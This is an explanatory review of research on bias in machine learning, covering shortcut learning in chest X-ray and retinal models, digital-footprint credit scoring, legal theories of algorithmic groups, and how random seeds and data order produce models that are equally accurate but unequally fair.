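How easily the models could recognize a characteristic was a poor predictor of their use of it, and the strength of its association with the finding in the hospital's data was a much better one. The models' ability to detect disease also varied by race. The average AUROC gap between the best-served and worst-served groups was 0.071, and deleting race only reduced it to 0.070. But the deletion was linear, so it removed only what a weighted sum can detect. A more flexible classifier could still identify sex (AUROC 0.97) and race (0.91) from the remaining numbers.

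Earlier work had also cast doubt on whether diagnostic models use race as a shortcut. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues compared the models' internal representations across racial groups. Sutariya and Petersen, summarising this research, note that models trained to detect a single disease encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on everyday photographs. Since those photographs would not have taught the network about race in X-rays, training on disease seems to have added little racial information. Sutariya and Petersen conclude that racial shortcut learning occurred "only to a minor degree, if at all", and that gaps in underdiagnosis tend to disappear after researchers account for age, sex and the distribution of disease. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation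 Models*, a chest X-ray foundation model separated racial groups more clearly, so these findings may not extend to every kind of model.

The evidence that models use these signals is stronger for age and sex. Ritvij Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, points out that if a model loses accuracy when information about age is deleted, it may have been using age as a shortcut, or the deletion may also have removed genuine signs of glaucoma, because ageing and glaucoma both change the optic disc. To tell these apart, Sharma paired each ill patient with a healthy one of about the same age and, where there were enough patients, the same sex. Age no longer predicts disease within these pairs, so deleting an age shortcut should not reduce accuracy, but deleting genuine signs of disease still should.

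In one collection of retinal photographs, deleting information about age and sex lowered the AUROC for glaucoma by up to 0.09. The loss was undetectable in 79 age-matched pairs. Sharma found the same pattern for an enlarged heart and for fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, and concluded that the models used age, and sometimes sex, as shortcuts. The test did not cover race and could not detect effects smaller than 0.005.

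In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) deliberately built training sets of brain scans in which Alzheimer's disease was linked to one sex or race, so that models could use that link as a shortcut. They then tested the models on scans with the opposite link. Performance fell clearly for sex but less for race, perhaps because a shortage of Black patients forced the researchers to use a milder imbalance. The experiment shows that models can learn such shortcuts from skewed data, but not how often hospitals' data are this skewed. Together with Kim and colleagues' results, it suggests that a model is most likely to use a group signal when the group and the disease are associated in its training data.

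### Equal ranking and unequal errors

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) offer another account of where the disparities arise. They examined 133 models, 117 of them for chest X-rays, and distinguished how well a model ranks patients within each group from how it classifies them at the cutoff all groups share.

None of the 117 models had a statistically significant racial difference in AUROC at either of the two hospitals that recorded race. But false-positive rates differed significantly by race in 107 models at the Boston hospital and in 54 at Stanford. The median difference between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 disease-free X-rays in Boston and 6 at Stanford.

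Suppose a model's scores in group A are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and the mean is 40 for healthy patients and 55 for ill ones. If the model flags everyone above 50, it will flag 16 per cent of healthy patients and 69 per cent of ill ones. If every score in group B is four points lower, the same cutoff flags 8 per cent of healthy patients and 54 per cent of ill ones. The AUROC is 0.86 in both groups, because subtracting four points from everyone in group B doesn't change the order of their scores.

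The Boston data contain a similar pattern. Among patients under 40, the models raised fewer false alarms for Hispanic patients than for white patients but missed more disease. They raised false alarms on a median of 13 of every 100 disease-free X-rays for Hispanic patients and 28 for white patients. Among X-rays that showed disease, they detected it in a median of 50 of every 100 for Hispanic patients and 70 for white patients. However, racial differences in missed disease were not statistically significant within either hospital as a whole.

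A non-significant difference may still be real. In Boston, the difference in AUROC typically had to reach about 0.08 to be significant, even before correcting for multiple tests, and the median observed difference was 0.06. Age was an exception to the general result, with significant differences in ranking within hospitals in 64 of the 117 models.

A model can rank patients equally well within each group and still use race. A model that lowered every score in group B by the same amount because of race would produce the pattern in the example. So would a calibrated model if the disease were rarer in group B. Kim and colleagues' deletion test is limited for the same reason, because they tried to narrow a gap in AUROC, which a uniform shift in one group's scores would not affect.

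Lotfinia and colleagues found that false-positive rates differed by about as much when they replaced the trained image networks with one whose internal numbers were random. Pretraining networks on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial category also made no clear difference. Evidently, error rates can be unequal even when the network has not learned about race from medical images. The researchers do not claim to have identified the cause.

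### Fairness that fails to transfer

Some of the training methods that Yang and colleagues tested in 2024 are meant to remove demographic shortcuts. On the Boston data, these methods closed gaps between groups in missed disease with little loss of AUROC. In the disease-free task, models with smaller error gaps tended to have larger calibration gaps, as expected from the conflict between fairness measures.

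The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals. A difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on is called distribution shift. Models that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but fairness in Boston did not reliably predict fairness elsewhere. Across 16 combinations of task and characteristic, the correlation between a model's gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere was negative in five and only weakly positive in three.

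The correlation between a model's fairness in Boston and its fairness elsewhere was 0.98 across age groups for fluid around the lungs, so a test in Boston would have been an excellent guide to fairness at other sites. But the correlation was −0.50 across combined groups of sex and race for a collapsed lung, meaning that models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. There is less evidence on race than on age and sex, because Stanford was the only outside source that recorded race.

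A model's performance can decline for everyone but decline more for one group, creating a gap between groups. One model, trained on Stanford data to recognise disease-free X-rays, had almost equal underdiagnosis rates for men and women at Stanford. When Yang and colleagues tested it in Boston, the rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 points for women.

The direction of a disparity can also change between datasets. In a collection from the US National Institutes of Health, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that underdiagnosis was most common among men and patients over 80, whereas in Boston it had been most common among women and the young. The figure for patients over 80 rests on very few X-rays, and the institutes admit people whose illnesses they are studying. Even so, a developer who expected the Boston pattern to recur would have been wrong. Comparisons between models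 can also reverse. CheXzero had smaller gaps than a conventional model on the Boston test data but generally larger gaps on collections from elsewhere.

Yang and colleagues found a partial way to predict fairness at new hospitals. They compared eight rules for choosing a model using only the Boston data, and tested each choice in 42 outside settings. Choosing the model with the least encoding led to smaller gaps on average than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Encoding is therefore a useful warning sign, even though it does not prove that a model uses the group information. But an average over 42 settings does not guarantee the same result at any particular hospital.

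### Remedies for shortcuts and thresholds

If shortcuts cause the disparities, making group signals harder to learn should reduce them. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) tried this with image augmentation, training models on chest X-rays that had been rotated, sheared, shrunk and warped. The distortions made race and age considerably harder to recognise. Disparities in error rates fell by 5 per cent for race, 14 per cent for age and 22 per cent for sex.

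Those percentages are relative, and the absolute changes were small. The racial disparity fell from 0.055 to 0.052, with wide and almost identical uncertainty ranges, and the age disparity in AUROC increased slightly. Augmentation requires few resources and no demographic records, but these results do not show that it solves the problem.

Sutariya and Petersen tried cropping X-rays to a box around the lungs. On Stanford X-rays, the AUROC for predicting race from the model's internal representation fell from 0.62 to 0.59, with almost no loss in diagnostic performance. The average racial difference in diagnostic AUROC fell from 0.078 to 0.068 on Stanford X-rays but rose slightly on Boston X-rays. Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them hid race more effectively, but it lowered diagnostic AUROC at Stanford from 0.74 to 0.70.

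Another approach removes group information from the model's internal representation. In adversarial training, a second network is trained to predict the patient's group from that representation, while the main network is trained to make the prediction fail. This method produced the smallest average gaps at outside hospitals in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Sharma found that a simpler method, linear deletion, passed linear checks, but a more flexible classifier could still detect age. Further training on the small glaucoma dataset also nearly doubled how strongly the glaucoma score tracked age in healthy eyes, while the AUROC stayed the same.

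Removing group signals from a model can also discard medical information. Sex, for example, affects breast cancer risk. Yang and colleagues suggest that in such cases a model should rely on the characteristic only as much as its causal effect warrants.

If the disparity arises at a shared cutoff, a hospital can change the cutoff without retraining the model. In the example above, lowering group B's cutoff from 50 to 46 would equalise both error rates. Lotter reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis by setting separate cutoffs for different X-ray views, which does not require knowing a patient's race. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend examining cutoffs first, although they did not test any new ones.

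Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already objected to separate cutoffs for each group because estimates for small groups are uncertain, the number of cutoffs multiplies as characteristics are combined, and people do not always report their race consistently. Separate cutoffs also cannot fix poor ranking, which matters for age. If a model ranks one group's patients less well, equalising false positive and false negative rates may require deliberately making the model's decisions worse for another group.

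When Yang and colleagues added the patient's group to CheXzero's text prompt, disparities shrank for some findings but not for pneumonia.

Models still need local testing even with these remedies. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, a lead author of the 2024 study, advised hospitals to train models on their own data when they have enough. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each hospital. When they pooled patients from all the hospitals, 40 of the 117 chest X-ray models appeared to rank racial groups unequally because the hospitals had contributed different proportions of each group.

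## Groups that only the algorithm defines

A model can also disadvantage people because of a pattern that seems unrelated to race, sex, age or any other protected characteristic. Some Dutch car insurers, for example, charged extra if a customer's flat number included a letter, such as 4A or 20C. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, presume that the insurers had found a correlation between such addresses and accidents. People who live at these addresses are an algorithmic group, meaning people whom a system treats alike because they share a pattern found by a machine, even though they do not think of themselves as a group. Scholars disagree about whether such treatment can be discrimination and, if it can't, whether it is wrong for some other reason.

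### Two kinds of algorithmic group

*The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) divides algorithmic groups into two kinds. Some are groups that people can understand but discrimination law does not protect, such as dog owners and video gamers. If a lender found a link between gaming and low earnings, gamers could find it harder to borrow. Other groups mean nothing to people because they are based on patterns of pixels, mouse movements or signals from a phone's motion sensor. Familiar data can also produce groups that people cannot understand. A program might sort social media users by how often they use certain words, and the resulting clusters may match no distinction that people make.

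Wachter assumes that neither kind of group correlates with a protected characteristic. If one did, it would be a proxy, and existing law could deal with it. Few real groups are free of such correlations. Wachter's own examples include single parents, most of whom are women.

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius try to construct an example in which the affected group has the same mix of ethnicities, sexes and ages as the whole country. An electricity company demands a deposit of €1,000, instead of the usual €100, from people who drive a certain model of car, live in a certain postcode and were born between 1981 and 1987. In the past, 5 per cent of such customers left owing an average of €1,000. The group cannot have the country's mix of ages, because its members were all born within seven years of each other. The two scholars admit that the example is far-fetched and that the categories overlap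 in practice.

To show that a group is defined only by the algorithm, someone would have to test whether the whole pattern predicts a protected characteristic, because many weak signals can combine to reveal one. The test requires data on that characteristic, which firms often lack.

### Credit scores from devices and typing habits

A German online furniture shop shipped goods before customers paid, so each sale was a small loan. From October 2015 it estimated the risk of default partly from a "digital footprint" of ten details that customers revealed by visiting the site and registering, such as their device, their email provider and whether they typed their names in lower case. *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2018) analysed 270,399 purchases from the shop. A customer counted as a defaulter if the debt went to a collection agency after three reminders.

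| Purchases by customers with a credit bureau score | Default rate (%) |
|---|---|
| All purchases | 0.94 |
| Desktop computer | 0.74 |
| Mobile phone | 2.14 |
| Apple's iOS operating system | 1.07 |
| Android operating system | 1.79 |
| T-Online email address | 0.51 |
| Yahoo email address | 1.96 |
| Order placed between midnight and 6 a.m. | 1.97 |
| Typing error in the email address | 5.09 |

Combining details separated customers further. The default rate was 0.36 per cent for people with a Mac and a T-Online email address, and about twelve times as high, 4.30 per cent, for people with an Android device and a Yahoo address. The footprint alone predicted default slightly better than the credit bureau's score (an AUROC of 0.696 compared with 0.683), and the two together reached 0.736.

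The footprint changed who could buy on credit. The shop had relied on the bureau score for purchases above about €1,100 and for customers unknown to a basic credit check. After it added the footprint, the acceptance rate rose from 39.0 to 40.1 per cent and the default rate fell from 3.62 to 2.33 per cent. Some people with low bureau scores but good footprints gained credit, while others with middling scores and poor footprints lost it. The footprint also gave the shop a more individual way to assess some customers without a bureau score, whom it had judged by the area they lived in.

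But the shop's predictions were only averages. It refused credit to anyone whose predicted default rate was above 10 per cent. If the predictions were accurate, about nine in ten customers just above that limit would have paid. The harm was modest because customers could still pay in advance, but a bank could use the same signals to decide on much larger loans. *Digital footprints and credit scoring* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2018) cites a news report that the insurer Admiral already used one of these signals, charging drivers with Hotmail addresses more.

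### Income and age behind the signals

Several of these signals may be proxies for income. Berg and colleagues cite Bertrand and Kamenica, who found that owning an iOS device was one of the best predictors of being in the top quarter of US incomes. T-Online sells relatively expensive internet packages to wealthier customers, while Yahoo and Hotmail are free. Other signals, such as shopping at night or mistyping an address, are harder to link to money. Berg and colleagues had no income data, so they compared signals that cost money to change with those that don't. The costly signals had an AUROC of 0.61, against 0.67 for the others, which suggests that the footprint measures more than wealth.

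T-Online may also be a proxy for age, because its customers tend to be older. Their odds of default were about 30 per cent lower than those of customers with the most common provider, and about 24 per cent lower after Berg and colleagues controlled for age, gender, region and details of the purchase. The estimates for the other signals barely changed, and none of those signals was strongly associated with age or gender.

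These checks show that the footprint does not predict default merely by revealing age or gender. They do not show that it affects all ages or both sexes equally. A signal can predict default within every age group and still be more common among the young, in which case young people will lose credit more often. Berg and colleagues also compared the signals with age and gender one at a time, and did not test for ethnicity. So even this well-documented case does not establish that Yahoo users or careless typists are a purely algorithmic group. (The bureau score is not a neutral baseline either, since German bureaus may use age, gender and address, which US law restricts.)

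### Artificial immutability

Discrimination law has traditionally focused on characteristics that people cannot change, that are irrelevant to the decision, that have attracted historical oppression or that mark out a recognised social group. Wachter concedes that algorithmic groups usually fail these tests. People who scroll slowly, for example, have no history of being oppressed, and a lender's use of software to assess them involves no judgment that they are inferior. Wachter still argues for protecting such groups because the law should let people plan their lives and compete for education, jobs, housing and credit. This requires decision criteria that are stable, transparent, ethically acceptable and connected to the decision by evidence or at least intuition.

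A criterion that people cannot control defeats this purpose, even if they were not born with the characteristic in question. Wachter names this condition artificial immutability and identifies five sources of it:

- Opacity: people don't know which group they are in, what defines it or how it affects the decision.
- Vagueness: they receive some information but cannot act on it. A bank might disclose that it considers online behaviour without explaining what good behaviour is.
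- Instability: the criteria change as the system learns, or the system behaves unpredictably in unusual cases.
- Involuntariness and invisibility: the system records things people do without choosing or noticing, such as eye movements in a video interview.
- Lack of a social concept: no word or shared idea describes the group, so its members cannot attach any meaning to belonging to it.

Wachter argues that transparency is not enough, because learning that an employer tracks eye movements doesn't give an applicant control over them. The argument is convincing for involuntary behaviour, but less so for opacity and vagueness, which are a lack of usable information. If the furniture shop told customers that capital letters and afternoon orders improved their chances, most could comply. Researchers could test this by telling some applicants the criteria and measuring whether their results improved.

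Such an experiment might also reveal a conflict between control and prediction. If everyone can easily produce a good signal, it no longer distinguishes people who will pay from people who won't. Berg and colleagues found that most of the footprint's predictive power came from signals that are expensive to change or that require attention at every purchase. They compare managing the footprint to wearing an expensive suit to the bank, as people once did, but say it would affect far more of everyday life. People who are given control over a criterion may therefore buy a different phone to improve their credit score.

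The five sources also vary from system to system. The shop's model was fairly stable, since a version fitted to purchases from the first five months predicted defaults in the last five months almost as well. Its signals are also understandable, which places its customers in Wachter's group of people whom others can describe but the law does not protect. Human decisions can be equally opaque and unstable, as when an interviewer rejects someone on a hunch. Unless there is a reason to treat software differently, the theory should apply to the interviewer as well.

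In the interview *How can we protect members of algorithmic groups from AI-generated unfair outcomes?* (Wachter and Sutcliffe, 2022), Wachter does not seek protection for every conceivable group, but wants firms to justify using a group whose membership people can't control when the decision could damage their life chances. A firm would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the decision, why the inference is relevant and why the method is reliable. This gives people a right to a justification but leaves open which justifications should succeed. The Dutch insurers, for example, might easily show that flat numbers predicted accidents but still struggle to convince anyone that the numbers were relevant.

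### Whether this is discrimination

A philosophical reply to proposals like Wachter's is that the word "discrimination" applies only when a group is systematically disadvantaged. A rule against people born on a Tuesday could in principle count as discrimination, even though they are not a recognised social group. But there is no evidence that any algorithmic group suffers systematic disadvantage, so lawmakers do not know which groups to protect. On this view, they should instead prevent algorithms from disproportionately burdening particular individuals.

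The reply has the advantage that it does not depend on whether a group has a social name. It also makes the dispute partly empirical. People born on a Tuesday can go elsewhere if one lender rejects them, but they are worse off as a group if lenders, employers and insurers all reject them for years. There is weak evidence of such a pattern for users of old email providers. A German shop found more defaults among Hotmail users, and a British insurer charged them more. But two firms are far too few to show systematic disadvantage, and these customers may simply have lower incomes.

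However, the lack of evidence may only mean that nobody has looked. People rejected because of their mouse movements cannot recognise one another, whereas women can notice that an employer hires few women. Wachter adds that the groups may exist only briefly, and that no obvious comparison group receives better treatment. Protecting individuals would avoid the need to identify a group. It would cover someone whom a lender rejects for using Yahoo, an employer rejects for using the wrong browser and an insurer charges more for living at 4A, even if nobody else is disadvantaged in all three ways. But regulators would still have to decide how large a burden is disproportionate, and each firm sees only its own share of that burden.

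Treatment can also be unfair without being discrimination. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius give three reasons why the electricity deposit might be unfair:

- It could deepen inequality if most of the people who must pay it are poor. A US online store, for example, charged rural customers more because they had fewer shops nearby, so poorer people tended to pay higher prices.
- The criteria seem irrelevant to the people affected.
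- The prediction is wrong for the 95 per cent who would never have left a debt.

The inequality objection is the most substantial, but it concerns poverty, which often correlates with ethnicity. Wrong predictions do not set algorithmic groups apart, because ordinary credit scoring also rates people by other people's records.

### The same rule at many firms

Creel and Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2021) that an arbitrary decision does not usually wrong anyone in itself. Suppose a manager interviews only people with purple shoelaces. The rule is arbitrary because it does not help the manager find good workers. But managers do not owe applicants a duty to pursue the firm's interests efficiently, so a rejected applicant is not wronged just because the rule fails to do so. The rule would wrong the applicant if it broke a promise about how the firm would choose, or if it served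 as a cover for racism.

When many employers adopt the same rule, however, applicants without purple shoelaces can no longer try elsewhere. Losing access to a large part of the job market is a serious harm that needs a justification. An arbitrary rule has no justification, and even one that helps firms find good workers may not have enough if the exclusion is severe.

Sharing a model can greatly increase the chance that a creditworthy applicant is rejected by every lender. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly reject 10 per cent of the applicants who would repay. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given creditworthy applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they use the same model, it is one in ten. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, and could also be equal for every protected group, so an audit of any one lender would not reveal the difference.

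Arbitrary rules can arise when a model overfits, or learns accidents of its training data. If the few graduates of one college in a dataset happened to be poor employees, a model might reject everyone from that college. Buying software from competing suppliers may not help if they all trained their models on the same data. Creel and Hellman cite image classifiers that made similar mistakes after different teams trained them on the same public dataset. They recommend breaking up monopolies and adding some randomness to decisions, so that the same person is not rejected everywhere.

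This proposal conflicts with part of Wachter's theory. Randomness and frequent changes make it harder for people to plan, which Wachter counts as a harm, but they also give a rejected person another chance. When every firm applies the same stable, well-known rule, people who can meet it can plan around it, but those who can't are shut out. Which problem is worse depends on how much rejections fall on the same people in practice.

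To find out, researchers would need to follow the same people across many firms and compare how often every firm rejects a qualified applicant with the rate expected if the firms' errors were independent. Researchers have begun to measure repeated rejection in hiring. If rejections are no more concentrated than independence predicts, Creel and Hellman's concern does not apply, though Wachter's complaint about control still could. If the rejections fall on people who share a lasting pattern, that would be evidence of systematic disadvantage, and "discrimination" would be a reasonable description. If the same people are rejected repeatedly for unrelated reasons, protecting individuals makes more sense than protecting groups.

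The study would have to count only applicants who would have repaid or performed well, because accurate lenders will all reject a truly bad risk. Lenders seldom learn what rejected applicants would have done. The furniture shop is an exception because, before October 2015, it accepted 96.7 per cent of customers in one large class of purchases, so it could observe many that its later system would have refused.

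### Open and closed lists of protected grounds

Whether a member of an algorithmic group can bring a case depends partly on how the law lists protected grounds, the characteristics on which it restricts unequal treatment. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius compare three ways of listing these grounds.

| Type of list | European example | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Employment Equality Directive | Religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation |
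| Semi-closed | Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights | Named grounds such as sex and race, plus "other status" |
| Open | Article 20 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights | Equality before the law, with no named grounds |

Under a closed list of protected grounds, firms know what they may not do, and elected lawmakers choose the grounds. But an applicant rejected because of their web browser has no claim unless they can show a link to a listed ground. Courts have been reluctant to extend such lists. Wachter notes that the EU's Court of Justice refused to treat obesity as a protected ground in its own right, although it may count as a disability in some cases. An open list would let the applicant challenge the browser rule directly, but it would also allow trivial complaints and leave firms unsure which criteria they could use.

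Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius recommend a semi-closed list of protected grounds combined with an open test of justification. A firm would have to show that its rule serves a legitimate aim, is necessary and does not impose a disproportionate disadvantage. Courts would demand stronger reasons when a criterion resembled one of the named grounds, and could gradually recognise new ones, such as poverty. Like Wachter's proposal, their approach shifts the argument from whether a group deserves protection to whether the firm has a good enough reason.

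Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius urge countries to adopt their own general non-discrimination clauses, binding companies as well as public bodies, because Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights applies only alongside another Convention right. This recommendation suits people with low incomes better than people with unusual mouse movements. The European Court of Human Rights interprets "other status" in Article 14 in light of the named grounds, so the term does not cover every difference in treatment, and a pattern without a social meaning resembles none of those grounds. Even under a general clause, an applicant would have to discover that an employer had recorded mouse movements before challenging their use in court.

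## Equally accurate models that harm different people

Suppose a bank tests two models on the same 1,000 applicants, 800 from a majority group and 200 from a minority.

| | Errors in the majority | Errors in the minority | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80 (10%) | 20 (10%) | 100 |
| Model 2 | 50 (6.25%) | 50 (25%) | 100 |

Both models are 90 per cent accurate, but a minority applicant is two and a half times as likely to suffer an error under model 2. Because both models make the same number of mistakes, training that minimises mistakes could produce either one. Which one the bank gets may depend on something as trivial as the order in which the computer processed past cases.

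A third model could have the same error rates as model 1 in both groups but make its 100 errors on entirely different people. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) uses "fairness multiplicity" for equally good models that differ on a fairness measure, and "predictive multiplicity" for those that give different predictions for individual cases.

### Underspecification

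Let F be the set of models that a training procedure could return, and let R(f) be the average loss of model f on the population that supplied the training data. The near-optimal models are

F* = {f in F : R(f) ≤ R_min + ε}

where R_min is the lowest average loss in F and ε is a small tolerance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many such models. This causes trouble when the models in F* behave differently in ways that matter to the people affected. The equation x + y = 10 has a similar problem, because it has many solutions and gives no reason to prefer any of them.

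Developers normally test a model on held-out cases, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. A good result shows that the model belongs to F*, but does not distinguish it from the other models in F*. Researchers often call F* the Rashomon set, after the Akira Kurosawa film in which four accounts of a murder conflict.

Some learned shortcuts appear in every well-fitted model, so underspecification does not explain them. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer model that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, so a model that ignored them would have been less accurate on the available data. Retraining alone would not remove this shortcut, or the reliance on the trait in the earlier loan example. Developers have to change the data or the objective.

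When training is underspecified, a better model may already exist at the same accuracy. A disparity that appears in only some retraining runs is a sign of underspecification, while one that appears in every run is more likely to come from the data or the objective. The second inference is less secure because a training method may favour the same kind of model every time, even when F* contains others.

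### Identical training with different random seeds

A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices a computer makes during training, such as a network's starting values. D'Amour and colleagues retrained models several times, changing only the seed, and confirmed that accuracy on held-out cases stayed nearly the same. They then ran stress tests, which examine behaviour that average accuracy can miss. They checked how much the stress-test results varied, whether ordinary accuracy predicted the variation, and whether the differences between models were systematic.

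One test compared ten models that identify skin conditions from photographs. The models differed only in the random starting values of their final training stage. The test measured accuracy by skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). Accuracy varied more between models for types II and IV than overall, so some models would have looked less fair than others.

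Small groups produce noisy results, so D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels to see how much variation chance would produce. Chance could easily explain the variation for type II (437 images, p = 0.29), type III (2,619 images, p = 0.54) and type V (109 images, p = 0.42). Only the variation for type IV (798 images, p = 0.03) looked systematic. This is weak evidence, because at least one of four independent tests would give a result that extreme by chance about 11 per cent of the time. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory.

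There was stronger evidence in ten models that detect diabetic eye disease. On images from a type of camera absent from the training data, the AUROC varied significantly more between models than on the standard test (p = 0.007). This result concerns cameras rather than groups of patients, but it could lead to a disparity between groups if clinics serving poorer areas used the unfamiliar camera.

The evidence on gender and language is clearer. Developers train the language model BERT on a large body of general text (pretraining) and then on labelled examples of a particular task (fine-tuning). D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times on each of two tasks, producing 100 models per task.

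In the first task, models scored how similar two sentences were. The researchers compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking", and repeated this for other occupations. They then measured how strongly each model's gender associations correlated with the share of women in those occupations in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 models, although all of them performed the task about equally well.

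In the second task, models worked out whom a pronoun referred to. Their accuracy ranged only from 96.0 to 96.5 per cent, but the correlation with occupational statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier researchers found a similar spread, from 0.31 to 0.55, between different types of system.

More accurate models did not reliably have stronger gender associations. The rank correlation between accuracy and strength of association was 0.21 for sentence similarity and 0.08 for pronouns, so a model does not need strong gender associations to do either task well. The random seed used in pretraining also affected the associations, especially for pronouns, where models built on the same pretrained version tended to have similar ones. A firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model may therefore inherit gender associations that depend partly on the seed its developer used.

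### The order of the training data

In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) investigated which random choices most affect fairness. They trained small neural networks to predict incomes from US census data and measured fairness by averaging the gaps between men and women in true positive and false positive rates. Across 50 runs, this average varied far more than overall performance.

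Training usually goes through the data many times, in a new random order each time. When the researchers kept these orders fixed and changed only the starting values, fairness rose and fell almost in unison across runs, with an average correlation of 0.94. The correlation was 0.04 when they changed only the orders. The order of the data therefore caused most of the variation in fairness.

Each training step adjusts the network to fit a small batch of cases, and the most recent batches affect fairness the most. Predictions for small groups are the least stable. High-income women were the rarest combination of sex and income in the data, and their predictions were almost twice as likely to change during later training as those of any other combination.

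Developers can use this effect to reduce or increase disparities. Ganesh and colleagues gave trained networks one more pass through the same data, ending with batches that contained equal numbers of high-earning and low-earning women. Disparities fell about as much as with established methods for reducing bias. When the final batches contained three low-earning women for every high-earning one, disparities grew beyond their original level, with little loss of overall accuracy. Someone could therefore make a model less fair without changing the training data or noticeably reducing its accuracy.

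Developers can measure this variation without many training runs by saving the model after each pass of a single run and testing every version. Ganesh and colleagues found that fairness varied across the later passes of one run in almost the same way as across separate runs. Data order may not be the main source of variation in larger networks. The skin-condition models differed in their starting values, but the evidence that this affected particular skin types was weak.

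Even without retraining, choices about how to evaluate fairness can give a single model very different scores, according to *Same Model, Different People* (2026).

### Arbitrary decisions about individuals

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, studied how much predictions about individuals depend on which past cases a developer happens to have. They drew many random samples from the same training data, trained a model on each, and compared the models' predictions for each person. Their measure, self-consistency, is the chance that two of these models agree. If B₁ models predict "yes" and B₀ predict "no", with B models in total, it is

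1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

For 100 models, self-consistency is 1 if they are unanimous, 0.82 if they split 90 to 10, and about 0.5 if they split evenly.

Using the COMPAS data on reoffending, the researchers trained 101 random forests, models that combine many decision trees. Self-consistency was below 0.7 for about half of the defendants and close to 0.5 for almost a quarter, whose predictions were little better than coin tosses. The problem affected racial groups almost equally, so comparing group averages would not have revealed it. In an older census dataset, however, predictions were more arbitrary for men than for women.

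Cooper and colleagues then combined the models and withheld a prediction whenever self-consistency was below 0.75. In the census data, the gap between men's and women's false-negative rates fell from 6.3 to 4.1 percentage points. The combined models would have been wrong about nearly 40 per cent of the people for whom they withheld a prediction. On the COMPAS data, the racial gap in false-positive rates was only 1.8 to 3.0 percentage points for combinations of simpler models.

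The researchers conclude that most measured unfairness in the standard datasets disappears after accounting for this variation. Many earlier studies had tested only a handful of models, whose disparities can differ widely by chance. This is a convincing criticism of those studies, but it does not show that systems in use treat groups equally. A court uses one model at a time, and that model's errors affect defendants regardless of the average across other possible models.

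Withholding predictions also leaves someone else to decide the hardest cases. With random forests, almost half of the COMPAS defendants would fall below the threshold, and the fairness figures do not cover the decisions people would then make about them. These results do not overturn ProPublica's finding about COMPAS, because Cooper and colleagues trained new models on the data rather than testing the tool's own scores.

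High self-consistency is not always good either, because models can agree and all be wrong. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that average self-consistency rises when more models misclassify the same people. A person whom every model misjudges may be worse off than one whose result depends on chance.

### Choosing a fairer model on purpose

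Multiplicity also lets a developer who finds both models in the opening example choose model 1 without losing accuracy. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a model with unequal effects almost always has a fairer alternative, and on that basis proposes a legal duty to search for one.

Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, calculated how much a deliberate search could gain. They treat a model as a list of yes-or-no decisions about particular people. If a person has probability p of being a positive case, the most accurate decision is "yes" when p is above 0.5 and "no" otherwise. Reversing that decision raises the chance of error by |2p − 1|, which is very small when p is near 0.5.

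Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, 400 of them women, and would reject 100 women who each have a 48 per cent chance of repaying. Approving them instead raises the chance of an error from 48 to 52 per cent for each woman, which adds four expected errors. Accuracy falls by 0.4 percentage points, and the approval rate for women rises by 25 points.

Dai and colleagues' method finds the decision reversals that bring the groups' selection rates together with the least loss of accuracy. They applied it to three datasets and also randomly sampled models whose accuracy was within two percentage points of the best possible.

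| Data | People | Accuracy lost to equalise selection rates | Decisions reversed by a random model |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit records | 1,000 | Under 0.5 points | 12% |
| Health records | 184,308 | Under 0.5 points | 5% |
| Census income records | 46,443 | Just over 2 points | 7% |

Random models were much less fair than the fairest model with the same tolerance. Taking the fairest of about 40 random models could still reduce the gap in selection rates by 46 per cent with the German data, but this achieved little with the health data.

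A fairer model also changes who benefits. When selection rates in the German data became equal, the fairest model had reversed decisions for 11.6 per cent of women and 3.3 per cent of men. Dai and colleagues warn that women may receive more arbitrary decisions. But because women started with the lower selection rate, the method only changes women's rejections to acceptances and men's acceptances to rejections.

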